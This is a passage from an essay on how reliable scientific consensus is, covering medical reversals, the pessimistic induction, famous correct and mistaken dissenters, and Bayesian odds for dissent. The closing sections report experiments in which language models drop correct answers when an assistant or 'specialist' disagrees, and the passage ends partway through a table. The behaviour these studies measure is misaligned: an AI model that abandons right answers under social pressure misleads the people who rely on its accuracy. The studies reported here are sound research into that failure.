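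A conclusion can become obsolete and still be true, as when a third drug replaces both drugs in a correct comparison. The experts judged by what was known in 2000, so they would have missed any errors that everyone still shared. Even so, 21% is probably one of the more useful figures in this literature, because its denominator is simply what researchers concluded. But those conclusions came from individual articles, and some may never have persuaded most liver specialists.

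Systematic reviews go out of date faster, though usually not because they turn out to be false. In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews, looking for new evidence important enough to call for an update. Half needed an update within 5.5 years, and 7% already needed one when they were published. But a new warning about side effects or a 50% change in the estimated size of a benefit was enough to count, so a review could need an update even if its main conclusion still held.

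Clinical guidelines come closer to a consensus, because a committee of specialists has to agree on them. In *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations* (2014), Neuman and colleagues studied 619 of the strongest recommendations from the two main American heart associations. When the committees next revised their guidelines, they kept 80% of these recommendations, downgraded or reversed 9%, and left out the other 11%, not always because they had changed their minds. They kept about 90% of the recommendations based on several randomised trials but only 74% of those based on expert opinion. Knowing what kind of evidence supports a recommendation therefore helps predict whether it will last.

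A guideline can also change even if nobody was wrong about the facts. American advice on mammograms before 50 has gone back and forth for decades. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* reports that medical organisations recommended them from the age of 40 in 1989, and that a National Institutes of Health conference concluded in 1997 that the data did not support this. The Senate then voted 98–0 for screening younger women, and the National Cancer Institute gave in. In 2009 a federal task force advised against routine screening for women in their forties, and in 2024 it reversed that advice. Throughout, much of the argument was about how many false alarms and unnecessary biopsies are acceptable for each death prevented, which a trial can't settle.

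### The pessimistic induction

Scientific theories are harder to count than treatments, and the best-known argument about them is more pessimistic than anything in the medical literature. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, the philosopher Laudan (1981) lists a dozen theories that were once successful but relied on things that don't exist. They include phlogiston and caloric, substances that supposedly escaped from burning materials and carried heat, respectively. The most impressive is the ether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Fresnel's ether theory made the strange prediction that the shadow of a round disc would have a bright spot at its centre, and experiments confirmed it. James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

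Laudan suggests that for every successful theory that got its basic entities right, one could find half a dozen successful ones that did not. If so, today's successful theories seem likely to fail too, an argument philosophers call the pessimistic induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, philosophers disagree about whether Laudan meant to predict what will happen to current theories or only to show that a theory's success is poor evidence of its truth.

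The second of these conclusions doesn't follow from a long list of failures. The philosopher Peter Lewis pointed out that the conclusion also depends on how many of the proposed theories were false. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which only 20 are true. All 20 true theories succeed, and so do 5% of the false ones, which is 49. Most successful theories are then false, but success has still raised a theory's chance of being true from 2% to 29%. If scientists later get better at proposing theories, so that half are true, and the success rates stay the same, a successful theory has a 95% chance of being true.

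Laudan's "half a dozen" is also a guess, and Laudan chose the examples on the list to make a point. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi instead randomly sampled 40 things that scientists have proposed, such as isotopes, quarks and the ether, from 1,046 entries in two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science. Scientists still accept 32 of them, have abandoned three and are debating the other five. But dictionaries of physics mostly include terms that physicists still use, so the sample favours things that scientists still accept. Mizrahi also compares lists of 32 and 42 current entities from journal searches with Laudan's 12 abandoned ones, but that comparison is uninformative because Laudan could have listed more.

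A different reply is that most science is recent. Fahrbach (2009), in *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change*, estimates that at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and argues that the most successful theories have been stable since then. In later work, Fahrbach points out that scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5% of the scientific work done to date. (Laudan does mention a more recent case outside the list, the belief of most geologists before the 1960s that continents don't move sideways.)

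Growth makes the record look better than it is, however, because most theories have not had long to fail. Suppose the number of new theories doubles every d years, and theories fall at a steady rate that would eliminate half of them every L years. The share of all theories ever proposed that are still standing is

L / (L + d)

If the number of theories ever proposed doubles every 20 years and half of the surviving theories are rejected every 100 years, 83% of all theories proposed so far would still be accepted. That is close to the 80% in Mizrahi's sample, yet seven out of eight current theories would be rejected within the next 300 years. Scientists in 1890 could also have said that most science was recent, so Fahrbach needs a reason to think that theories of a given age are rejected less often now than in the past. The best reason is probably that scientists test theories much more severely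 than they used to.

### What survives when a theory falls

Parts of a failed theory may remain useful. Physicists have abandoned the ether that Fresnel believed carried light, but they still use his equations for how much light a surface reflects, because the equations also follow from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's but had to recover Newton's law as an approximation. Mercury's orbit rotates by roughly 574 arcseconds each century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets, calculated with Newton's law, explains about 531 of these, and Einstein's theory explained the remaining 43.

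Philosophers who believe that successful science is at least roughly true therefore try to separate the parts of a theory that produced its successes from the parts that didn't contribute. Kyle Stanford objects that this is too easy in hindsight. If we use current theory to judge both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, the two will naturally match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another philosopher, Stathis Psillos, replies that one can work out why a theory succeeded without knowing what replaced it, as Einstein could with Newton's. That seems fair for Newton's theory, but it is less help in judging a current one. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* notes that scientists surely hold some beliefs that will last, but that they can't use this kind of argument to identify exactly which.

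Claims close to observation tend to outlast the explanations for them. In 1983, gastroenterologists knew that acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers and that the ulcers tended to return. They attributed the relapses to an underlying predisposition. Both observations survived the discovery of *H. pylori*, but that explanation did not. An error rate for "the acid theory" would have to count the observations and the explanation as one claim.

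### Vickers's test for claims that will last

The philosopher Peter Vickers proposes a way to identify scientific claims that will last without examining the science itself. According to Durham University, where Vickers works, a claim qualifies if at least 95% of the scientists in the field would call it a scientific fact and those scientists form a large, varied community spread over many countries. Vickers says no claim that met these criteria has been overturned.

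The usual examples of mistaken consensus fail the test. Vickers's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* mentions the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, the idea that skull shape reveals mental strengths, and the fierce opposition to continental drift. The astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had no large international profession to check them, the skull theory was always controversial, and drift had serious supporters in Britain and South Africa, though most American geologists rejected it. The old view of ulcers would also have failed, since specialists had no agreed explanation of why some people got them.

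Harder cases come from the twentieth century. Physicists assumed until 1956 that the laws of nature treat a process and its mirror image alike, a principle called parity. Two physicists then noticed that nobody had checked this for the weak nuclear force, which causes radioactive decay, and an experiment soon showed that the weak force violates it. Biology textbooks said for about thirty years that human cells have 48 chromosomes, until better microscope preparations showed 46 in 1956. Vickers could answer that physicists had only assumed parity, or that only a small community had counted chromosomes. Both answers are reasonable, but nobody polled these scientists at the time, and it is easy to decide afterwards that a failed consensus was never a proper one.

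The result of a poll also depends on which specialists it includes. In March 2020 the WHO announced on Twitter, under the heading "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. Many infectious disease specialists believed that few diseases spread through the air over long distances, but air pollution specialists knew that much larger particles could travel for miles. The WHO acknowledged airborne transmission only gradually over the next two years. The claim would have failed Vickers's test if the poll had included air pollution specialists, but it might have passed if the poll had included only infectious disease specialists.

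A record of no failures is also weaker evidence when it covers fewer claims. If 100 independent claims had passed the test and none had later failed, the true failure rate could still be 3%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. With 1,000 claims, the corresponding rate is 0.3%. There are thousands of claims that nearly every scientist would call facts, such as that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, but many of them depend on one another, and many are too new to have had much opportunity to fail. Dellsén argues that near-unanimity can also be a sign of groupthink, although Vickers's requirement of a diverse community should make that less likely.

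There are other reasons to expect fewer reversals in mature fields. According to Scientific American, complete reversals happen mainly in young fields, where researchers are testing old assumptions for the first time, and on questions under political pressure. When Michelson and Morley looked for the ether in 1887 and found nothing, Britain's first specialised physics society was only 13 years old. The overturning of parity conservation was arguably the last reversal on that scale in particle physics.

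### What rates to assume

The table gives rough ranges for someone who knows only what kind of claim they are looking at. The ranges are judgements based on the studies above, and those for untested practices and for theories are little better than educated guesses.

| Type of claim | What "wrong" means here | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| One positive result in a social science paper | There is no such effect, or it goes the other way | 20–45% |
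| One positive laboratory experiment in biomedicine | A careful repetition does not match it | 50–85% |
| Established medical practice that a major trial has tested | It is no better than a lesser alternative | 15–40% |
| Established medical practice chosen at random | It is no better than a lesser alternative | 5–25% |
| Strong guideline recommendation | The next edition weakens, reverses or omits it | 10–25% |
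| A field's leading explanation of how something works | Scientists replace its central mechanism within a century | 10–50% |
| Specific claim that nearly everyone in a large, diverse field calls a fact | Scientists withdraw it | Below 1% |

The chances in different rows are not comparable. An experiment's result can fail to repeat and still be right, and a committee can drop a recommendation because everyone already follows it. A 25% chance that a practice is useless also doesn't mean that the most popular alternative has a 25% chance of working. Most alternatives to a consensus are wrong, and when a consensus is overturned, the replacement is often something few of its critics had proposed.

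Nobody seems to have measured the error rate of consensus itself. That would take a random sample of claims that experts agreed on at some earlier date, such as those in the textbooks and guidelines of 1975, with a record of how strongly they agreed and what evidence they had. Specialists who didn't know which claims had once been popular would then judge which ones had held up. Poynard and colleagues came closest, but they sampled the conclusions of individual articles in one branch of medicine. It is therefore unclear how much more reliable a claim becomes as agreement rises from 80% to 95%, or how much of that gain comes from the agreement rather than the evidence that produced it.

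## Dissenters who turned out right, and those who did not

People who reject a scientific consensus often compare themselves to Semmelweis or Wegener. The strength of the comparison depends on the evidence those dissenters had at the time, which popular accounts tend to omit or exaggerate.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students, who also performed autopsies, staffed the first, and midwives staffed the second. Childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth, killed far more women in the first clinic. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a junior doctor there, concluded that the staff were carrying decaying matter on their hands from corpses to patients, and made them wash in a chlorine solution. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, report that the share of mothers who died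 of the fever fell from more than 7% in 1840–1846 to 1.27% in 1848.

Documents that Kadar and Croft translated show that some doctors had a respectable objection to Semmelweis's evidence for handwashing. Epidemics of childbed fever came and went, so a fall in deaths after handwashing began didn't prove that handwashing had caused it. An editorial in a Paris medical journal made this argument in 1850, and Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, rejected the evidence for the same reason. The popular story is instead that doctors were too proud to believe their own hands could kill.

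The first results for handwashing were also weak. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, report a death rate of 3.04% over the first seven months of handwashing. The rate had also been below 4% in each of the first three months of 1847, before handwashing began. A supporter's editorial that December said the rate had fallen from 18% to 2.45%, which treated two unusually bad months as typical.

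The 1848 figures were much better evidence. The hospital assigned women to a clinic mostly by the day they arrived, so the two groups should have been similar. That year the death rate was 1.27% in the first clinic and 1.33% in the second, closing a gap that had lasted for years. If an epidemic had faded, the second clinic should have improved too, but it hadn't.

Semmelweis had weaker evidence for his theory than for handwashing itself. He held that decaying organic matter caused every case of childbed fever, and a professor in Copenhagen found it hard to believe that the small amount under a fingernail could kill anyone. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, Tulodziecki (2013) argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for. According to Lynøe and colleagues, many doctors adopted handwashing without accepting the theory. Louis Pasteur did not grow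 the responsible bacterium from a patient's blood until about 30 years later, according to *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*.

### Wegener and continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, published a book in 1915 arguing that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. This explained why distant continents have matching coastlines, fossils and rock formations, and why some rocks formed in climates unlike today's. Trefil points out that Wegener directed a major research institution and that scientists debated his book, so he wasn't an ignored outsider.

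Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, denies the usual explanation that geologists rejected drift because nobody could say what moved the continents. Wegener's own suggestions, which included the pull of the tides, were unconvincing. But the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents beneath the crust, which carry the continents along. Many geologists read his papers, and his explanation is close to the modern one.

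American geologists also objected that drift conflicted with a model of how the crust floats, which had predicted gravity measurements across the United States very accurately. They thought Wegener had chosen his theory first and looked for evidence afterwards. In the early 1930s, two of them explained the fossils by proposing that animals had crossed between continents on strips of land that later sank. The only evidence for most of these land bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain. *American Intransigence* argues that the case against drift never justified rejecting it, and blames the rejection on a few powerful geologists. That seems fair as a criticism of their contempt for the idea, but it is less clear that drift deserved better than even odds in 1930.

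New kinds of evidence settled the question of whether continents move. In the 1950s, magnetism in old rocks showed that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved. Geophysicists then reasoned that the sea floor should carry parallel magnetic stripes if new floor spreads outwards from underwater ridges while the Earth's magnetic field repeatedly reverses. They had confirmed this by 1966, about 50 years after Wegener's book.

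### Marshall and Warren on ulcers

Most researchers had apparently lost interest in the bacterial theory of ulcers before the 1954 study that found no bacteria. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before that study, and only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. So the usual story, in which researchers dropped the theory because of the 1954 study, also needs correcting. Zollman used that version to motivate his model.

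One reason was that an earlier dissent had failed. Edward Rosenow had blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgery to remove the source. Other researchers couldn't reproduce his results. A gastroenterologist who heard in 1983 that bacteria cause ulcers could reasonably have remembered that a similar claim had already failed.

*Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that the Australian gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's submission to its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 59 of the 67 it received. Specialists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there, and most people who carry *H. pylori* never get an ulcer. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, but he developed stomach inflammation that healed on its own, not an ulcer.

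Treatment trials were far more convincing. In a trial of 100 patients that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of those who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who didn't. Critics replied that bismuth, one of the drugs in the trial, might protect the stomach in some way other than killing the bacteria. An Austrian team then ran a trial without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2% of those who also took antibiotics. In 1994, 11 years after the rejected submission, a National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics.

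### Shechtman and quasicrystals

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, passed electrons through an aluminium–manganese alloy and saw a pattern of spots with tenfold symmetry. Scientists believed that the atoms in every crystal form a repeating arrangement, which cannot have that symmetry. The obvious explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together and look like a single unusual one. According to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011), Shechtman narrowed the beam to an area too small to hold several twins and still saw the whole pattern of spots.

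Hargittai's *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery* describes the colleagues who helped Shechtman, though people often tell the story as one man against his profession. John Cahn, a senior scientist at the bureau, first dismissed the pattern as twinning, but when he saw the data in 1984 he urged the bureau to make it a priority. Even the journal that rejected the first paper said it was not criticising the technical quality. APS's *Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry* reports that after a shorter paper appeared in November 1984, other laboratories called Shechtman within days to say they saw the same thing.

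The best remaining objection was that an ordinary crystal might produce such a pattern if its repeating unit were very large. The samples were too small and flawed for X-rays to rule this out. In 1987 a Japanese team made a stable alloy that grew into large, nearly perfect grains. An ordinary crystal would have needed hundreds of thousands of atoms in each repeating unit to match the new measurements. Most critics gave in, but Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, continued to dissent until he died in 1994.

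### Dissenters who were wrong

The bureau's review board hesitated over Shechtman's paper because, Hargittai reports, it feared "another polywater". In the 1960s Soviet chemists had announced a syrupy form of water, made in very fine glass tubes. Laboratories in several countries, including some at the bureau, made it too before chemists found that it was ordinary water full of impurities.

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water. Their evidence was that the jar gave off more heat than chemical reactions could explain. A few laboratories soon reported similar results. But ordinary fusion of this kind releases nearly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to kill anyone who stayed nearby, and Fleischmann and Pons were unharmed. Georgia Tech withdrew its confirmation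 within days because its neutron detector had been reacting to heat. By November, a US Department of Energy panel had found the evidence for cold fusion unpersuasive.

Peter Duesberg was a leading expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In 1987 he argued that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and he later blamed recreational drugs and the HIV drug AZT. Some of his doubts were reasonable at first, because researchers could find the virus in very few of a patient's immune cells. But haemophiliacs offered a good test, since some had caught HIV from their clotting treatments and others had not. Darby and colleagues (1995) found that the yearly death rate among British men with severe haemophilia stayed at about 8 per 1,000 in those without HIV and rose to 81 per 1,000 in those with it. Duesberg never changed his mind, and his ideas influenced South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki, whose government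 delayed giving people HIV drugs. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 330,000 people died because of the delay.

### What could have told them apart

Eminence would not have shown which of these dissenters were right. Marshall, who was right, was still in training, while Fleischmann, Duesberg and Pauling were all far more distinguished and turned out to be wrong. Hostility would not have helped either, since scientists insulted both Wegener, who was right, and Pons, who was wrong. Even early replication is less useful than it sounds. Many laboratories reported making polywater, which turned out not to exist, while few clinics at first confirmed Semmelweis's results, which were correct.

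A better sign that dissenters were right is that their results held up as the measurements improved. Larger and purer quasicrystals gave sharper patterns, and antibiotics still prevented ulcers from returning when the Austrian team left out the bismuth. Polywater disappeared when chemists kept their tubes clean, and the extra heat from cold fusion mostly disappeared in careful experiments.

It also helps to ask whether the dissenters tried hard to prove themselves wrong. Shechtman spent his first afternoon looking for twinned crystals, which could have explained his result conventionally, according to NIST's *The Nobel Moment*. Fleischmann and Pons called a press conference before reporting the obvious control experiment, the same cell with ordinary water.

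Another useful question is how much well-tested science the claim would overturn. Quasicrystals contradicted a rule drawn from the crystals examined so far, but mathematicians already knew that a pattern could be orderly without repeating. Cold fusion required a nuclear reaction without its usual radiation. This test can mislead, though, since the same reasoning led the Copenhagen professor to doubt that a speck of matter could kill.

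These signs come from a handful of famous cases, and patterns are easy to find once the outcomes are known. They would also have been little help in judging Wegener's theory when he proposed it, because the measurements that vindicated him came decades later.

### How likely a dissent is to be right

Suppose that 5 out of 100 consensus positions are wrong, that each has ten rival claims, and that one rival is right wherever the consensus is wrong. Then 5 out of 1,000 dissenting claims are right. A dissent picked at random has a 0.5% chance, even though the consensus fails 5% of the time. In general:

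chance that a dissent is right = e × c / n

Here e is the share of consensus positions that are wrong, c is the chance that one of the existing rivals is right when the consensus is wrong, and n is the number of rivals.

| Consensus wrong (e) | A rival is right when it is (c) | Rivals (n) | Chance that a given dissent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 10 | 0.1% |
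| 20% | 100% | 10 | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 2 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 0.25% |
| 20% | 50% | 2 | 5% |

Ten rival explanations is a plausible number. Radomski and colleagues cite a history of ulcer research that lists eight factors researchers took seriously at one time or another. A critic who says only that the consensus is wrong has the full 5% chance of being right. Duesberg claimed more, because he also proposed an alternative cause of AIDS.

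These figures are for someone who knows nothing about the particular dissent, and good evidence can change them quickly. Suppose a dissent starts with a 0.5% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 199. A first study then gets a result that is 20 times as likely if the dissent is true as if it is false, and a later trial gets one that is 50 times as likely. The study raises the chance to about 9%, and the trial to about 83%. Something like this may have happened with ulcers between 1984 and the early 1990s.

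Famous stories give a very different impression because people mostly remember the dissenters who were right. If all five of the correct dissenters become famous, and so do five of the 995 who were wrong, half of the famous dissenters will have been right. In a 2004 talk at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the physicist Brian Josephson defended phenomena that most scientists reject, including cold fusion, and cited Wegener as an example of scientists dismissing something real. But we can infer very little about cold fusion from Wegener's success without knowing how many rejected ideas stayed rejected.

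### How often the mavericks really were mavericks

In *Learning to Love Scientific Consensus*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists supposedly ridiculed by their peers and later vindicated. He judged that only about a third fitted the description. The chemist Svante Arrhenius's examiners were unimpressed, for example, but leading chemists were soon competing to work with him. Most of the ten won acceptance within about ten years.

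Alexander concludes that it is very rare for more than 90% of scientists to believe something that smarter people know to be false. He had often thought that he was defying a consensus, only to find that scientists already agreed with him. For instance, he worried that they were ignoring the replication crisis, but a poll in *Nature* showed that 90% of them thought there was one.

He raises two good objections to his own view. It is hard to refute, because he can count any past error as science correcting itself and any current dispute as the start of a correction. He is also comparing the consensus with his own opinion of what is true, which may have followed the consensus. A further problem is that his list includes only dissenters whom scientists eventually accepted. It omits anyone who is right but still rejected, so the usual wait for acceptance looks shorter than it is. His ten names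 also stop at the letter D, which leaves out Semmelweis and Wegener.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) makes a serious case for trusting experts less. Yudkowsky argues that their reliability depends on whether anyone who could correct a mistake would gain by doing so. House prices can stay too high, for example, because people who notice have no easy way to bet against them. Something similar may have slowed ulcer research. Acid-reducing drugs were among the most widely prescribed in the world, and their makers had little reason to test a short course of antibiotics that might replace them. Incentives like these are a good reason to trust a consensus less, but they don't show which of its rivals is right.

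### When it was reasonable to doubt a correct dissent

People who had little confidence in a dissenting view that later proved right may still have been correct at the time. They were mistaken only if the evidence then available justified more confidence, so any judgement of them has to rest on that evidence alone.

By that standard, Cahn was right to suspect twinning in 1982, when he had only heard about the pattern. Shechtman himself warns in *Quasi-Periodic Crystals* (2013) that most surprises of this kind turn out to be artefacts. Pauling's doubts were no longer justified after 1987. It was sensible for a gastroenterologist to give the bacterial theory a 10% chance in 1984, but doing so in 1994 meant ignoring several good trials. Anyone who believed Wegener in 1915 just because the experts were rude to him was right only by luck.

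Klein's doubts were defensible at the end of 1847 and much less so a year later. But even in 1847 he had good reason to keep the chlorine handwashing. Childbed fever had been killing at least 238 women a year in his clinic, and 45 died of it in 1848. If he had given handwashing only a 5% chance of saving about 190 women a year, it would still have saved about ten a year on average, and the only expense was some chlorine solution.

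## Experiments that attribute an answer to an expert

An experimenter can come close to separating the effect of evidence from the effect of an expert's standing by asking a language model the same question several times with the same evidence, changing only the person who supposedly endorses an answer. If the model's answers change more than they would between identical requests, the endorser's status must be responsible. Economists study hiring discrimination the same way, by sending employers identical CVs under different names. Nobody can run such an experiment on the specialists of 1984 to find out how much of their doubt about bacteria came from the evidence and how much from the standing of the people who shared it.

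### A second opinion without reasons

Tang and Lin probably ran the most careful of these experiments. They collected 1,989 yes-or-no questions (890 from medical abstracts, 299 from scientific papers and 800 about contracts), each with an excerpt that should settle the answer. They saved a model's first answer, then followed up with three different prompts. In the first two, a second assistant disagreed without giving a reason. It was anonymous in one and presented as a specialist in the field in the other. The third prompt only asked the model to reconsider.

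The request to reconsider is an important control because models change some answers even when nobody disagrees with them. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 2.8% of its correct answers when only asked to reconsider, compared with 16.9% when the specialist disagreed. Disagreement from the specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models that Tang and Lin tested on the full set, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. The models changed 22.7% of their answers in medicine and 18.7% in law, but only 8.8% in science.

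All five models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Their accuracy still fell because they had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

### How selective a model has to be

Tang and Lin turn this into an exact rule. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, h the share of right answers that the model changes, and b the share of wrong answers that it changes. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so

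change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

Revision therefore helps only if

b / h > a / (1 − a)

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If it changes 5% of its correct answers, it loses 45. To break even, it has to correct 45 of its 100 wrong answers, which means changing wrong answers nine times as often as right ones. If it changes more than about 11% of its correct answers, it can't break even, because it loses more than the 100 it could gain. A model that is right 99% of the time has to change wrong answers 99 times as often as right ones. On multiple-choice questions the ratio has to be even higher, since a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

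The table shows how the models did when the specialist disagreed. The last four models each answered at most 250 questions, with slightly different prompts, so their results are not directly comparable with the others'.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Ratio (ratio needed) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 (5.8) | −16.1 points |
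| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 (6.7) | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 (8.7) | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 (4.9) | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 (7.1) | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 (8.3) | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 (9.0) | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 (8.8) | −2.7 |
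| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 (8.3) | +0.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 deferred almost as often when its original answer was right as when it was wrong. The two small open models, Llama and Mistral, changed more than 60% of their wrong answers and came much closer to gaining as many right answers as they lost.

Claude Opus 4.8 is the only model that passed, but its result rests on seven changed answers, of which four were corrections and three were new mistakes. It changed the same share of its answers when the prompt only asked it to reconsider, so it seems to have passed by ignoring the specialist. That was right here because the specialist provided no useful information, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a specialist who did.

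### When giving way is rational

The second assistant always contradicted the model, so it was right only when the model was wrong, which was between 10% and 17% of the time. The model had no way of knowing this, so these losses don't measure how irrational the models are.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and reasonably estimates that specialists are right 95% of the time on such questions. If their errors are independent, the specialist is right and the model wrong on 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of questions, and the reverse happens on 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The specialist is therefore right in about 68% of disagreements, so the model should switch to the specialist's answer. In this experiment, the accuracy of a model that always switched would fall from 90% to 10%. Tang and Lin accept in an appendix that an expert label can rationally change a model's answer, depending on how reliable such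 experts are.

This defence is limited because the excerpt usually contained the answer, so a model could check the excerpt again and had little need for anyone's opinion. The "specialist" was also just another assistant that the prompt called a specialist, which is a weak reason to expect 95% accuracy.

The ratio in the table is also stronger evidence than the accuracy losses. A model that can tell which of its answers are shaky should mostly give way on those, whatever it believes about specialists in general. Claude Sonnet 4 gave way at almost the same rate whether its answer was right or wrong.

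### How much of the effect comes from the title

Much of the harm came from disagreement itself rather than expertise. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 22.0% of its correct answers when an anonymous assistant disagreed and 23.3% when the specialist did. Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned fewer when the specialist disagreed. Across the five models, the effect of the specialist title on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4.

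In the main experiment, filler text made the prompts differ in more than the specialist's title. Tang and Lin therefore ran a fairer comparison in which the anonymous assistant and the specialist gave the same two-sentence argument, with no filler. In three older models, the specialist's title raised the share of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points. In four newer models, the increase was 1.2 to 2.4 points. It was not statistically significant in any one of the four, but it averaged 2.0 points across them, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 3.3.

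That effect is fairly small, but it also appears in newer models. When the assistants gave only an answer, GPT-5.6 Terra changed its own answer 6.8 points more often for the specialist assistant than for the anonymous one. Other researchers have found that human experts influence models more than other models do, so a human specialist might have had a larger effect. Tang and Lin also cite work showing that authority cues bias models that grade other models' answers.

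The models responded to how reliable the specialist sounded. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8% of its answers for a specialist, 1.4% for one who "may be wrong", and 8.8% for one who had answered similar questions correctly before. The order was the same for the other four models in this test. "May be wrong" is weaker evidence about a specialist than a track record, because it is true of every specialist. Yet in four of the five models the disclaimer had at least as large an effect as the track record, so the models may have been responding more to the tone of the prompt than to what it implied about accuracy.

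### From first-year student to physician

An experiment has to compare several levels of expertise to show whether models treat it as a matter of degree. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) did this with 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using exam questions in medicine, law and algebra. It added a line after each question attributing an answer to a particular person. In medicine, this person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Each endorsed the right answer in one version of the question and a wrong answer in another.

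Endorsements from higher-ranked people generally have a larger effect. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right by itself. Its accuracy fell by 35.6 points when a physician endorsed a wrong answer and by 1.9 points when a first-year student did. It also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong.

But when the physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points to 92.4%, compared with 18.7% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. If real physicians were right 90% of the time, and were no more likely to err on the questions the model finds hard, listening to them would raise its accuracy from 54.3% to about 85%. Listening would help as long as they were right more than about 48% of the time. Always following physicians who are right 90% of the time would raise accuracy to 90%, which is Raz's argument for deferring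 to experts. So the model seems to defer slightly too little to physicians who are usually right, even though its deference looks like a dangerous bias when the physician is always wrong.

Some other results are stranger. Mammen and colleagues report that the same model's accuracy fell 12.7 points when a first-year student endorsed the right answer. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose 18.1 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Most likely, the extra line changed how the model handled the question, independently of what it implied about expertise.

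The study is also weak evidence about models that reason before they answer. Mammen and colleagues tested four such models and found them about as susceptible as the rest. But they read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, without letting it write out its reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7% on the same medical questions when no one had endorsed an answer, which is about what guessing would give.

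### Separating sources from users inside a model

In Kumar and Chopra's trivia experiment, a wrong answer from a "verified source" raised GPT-5.4's share of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the same answer from a user claiming expertise lowered it by 3.1. For Grok 4.20, the source raised the share by 79.6 points and the user raised it by 0.8. These two models therefore don't seem to give in to just anyone who states an answer firmly. The results also suggest that developers' efforts to stop models from agreeing with users did little to stop them from accepting wrong answers from sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, abandoning only 0.6% of its correct answers when the source contradicted them.

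Kumar and Chopra then looked for the difference inside open models. They recorded a model's internal activity with and without each kind of endorsement and took the average difference as the pattern for that kind. Next, they removed one pattern at a time while the model answered. The table shows how agreement with a wrong answer changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Pattern removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
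|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
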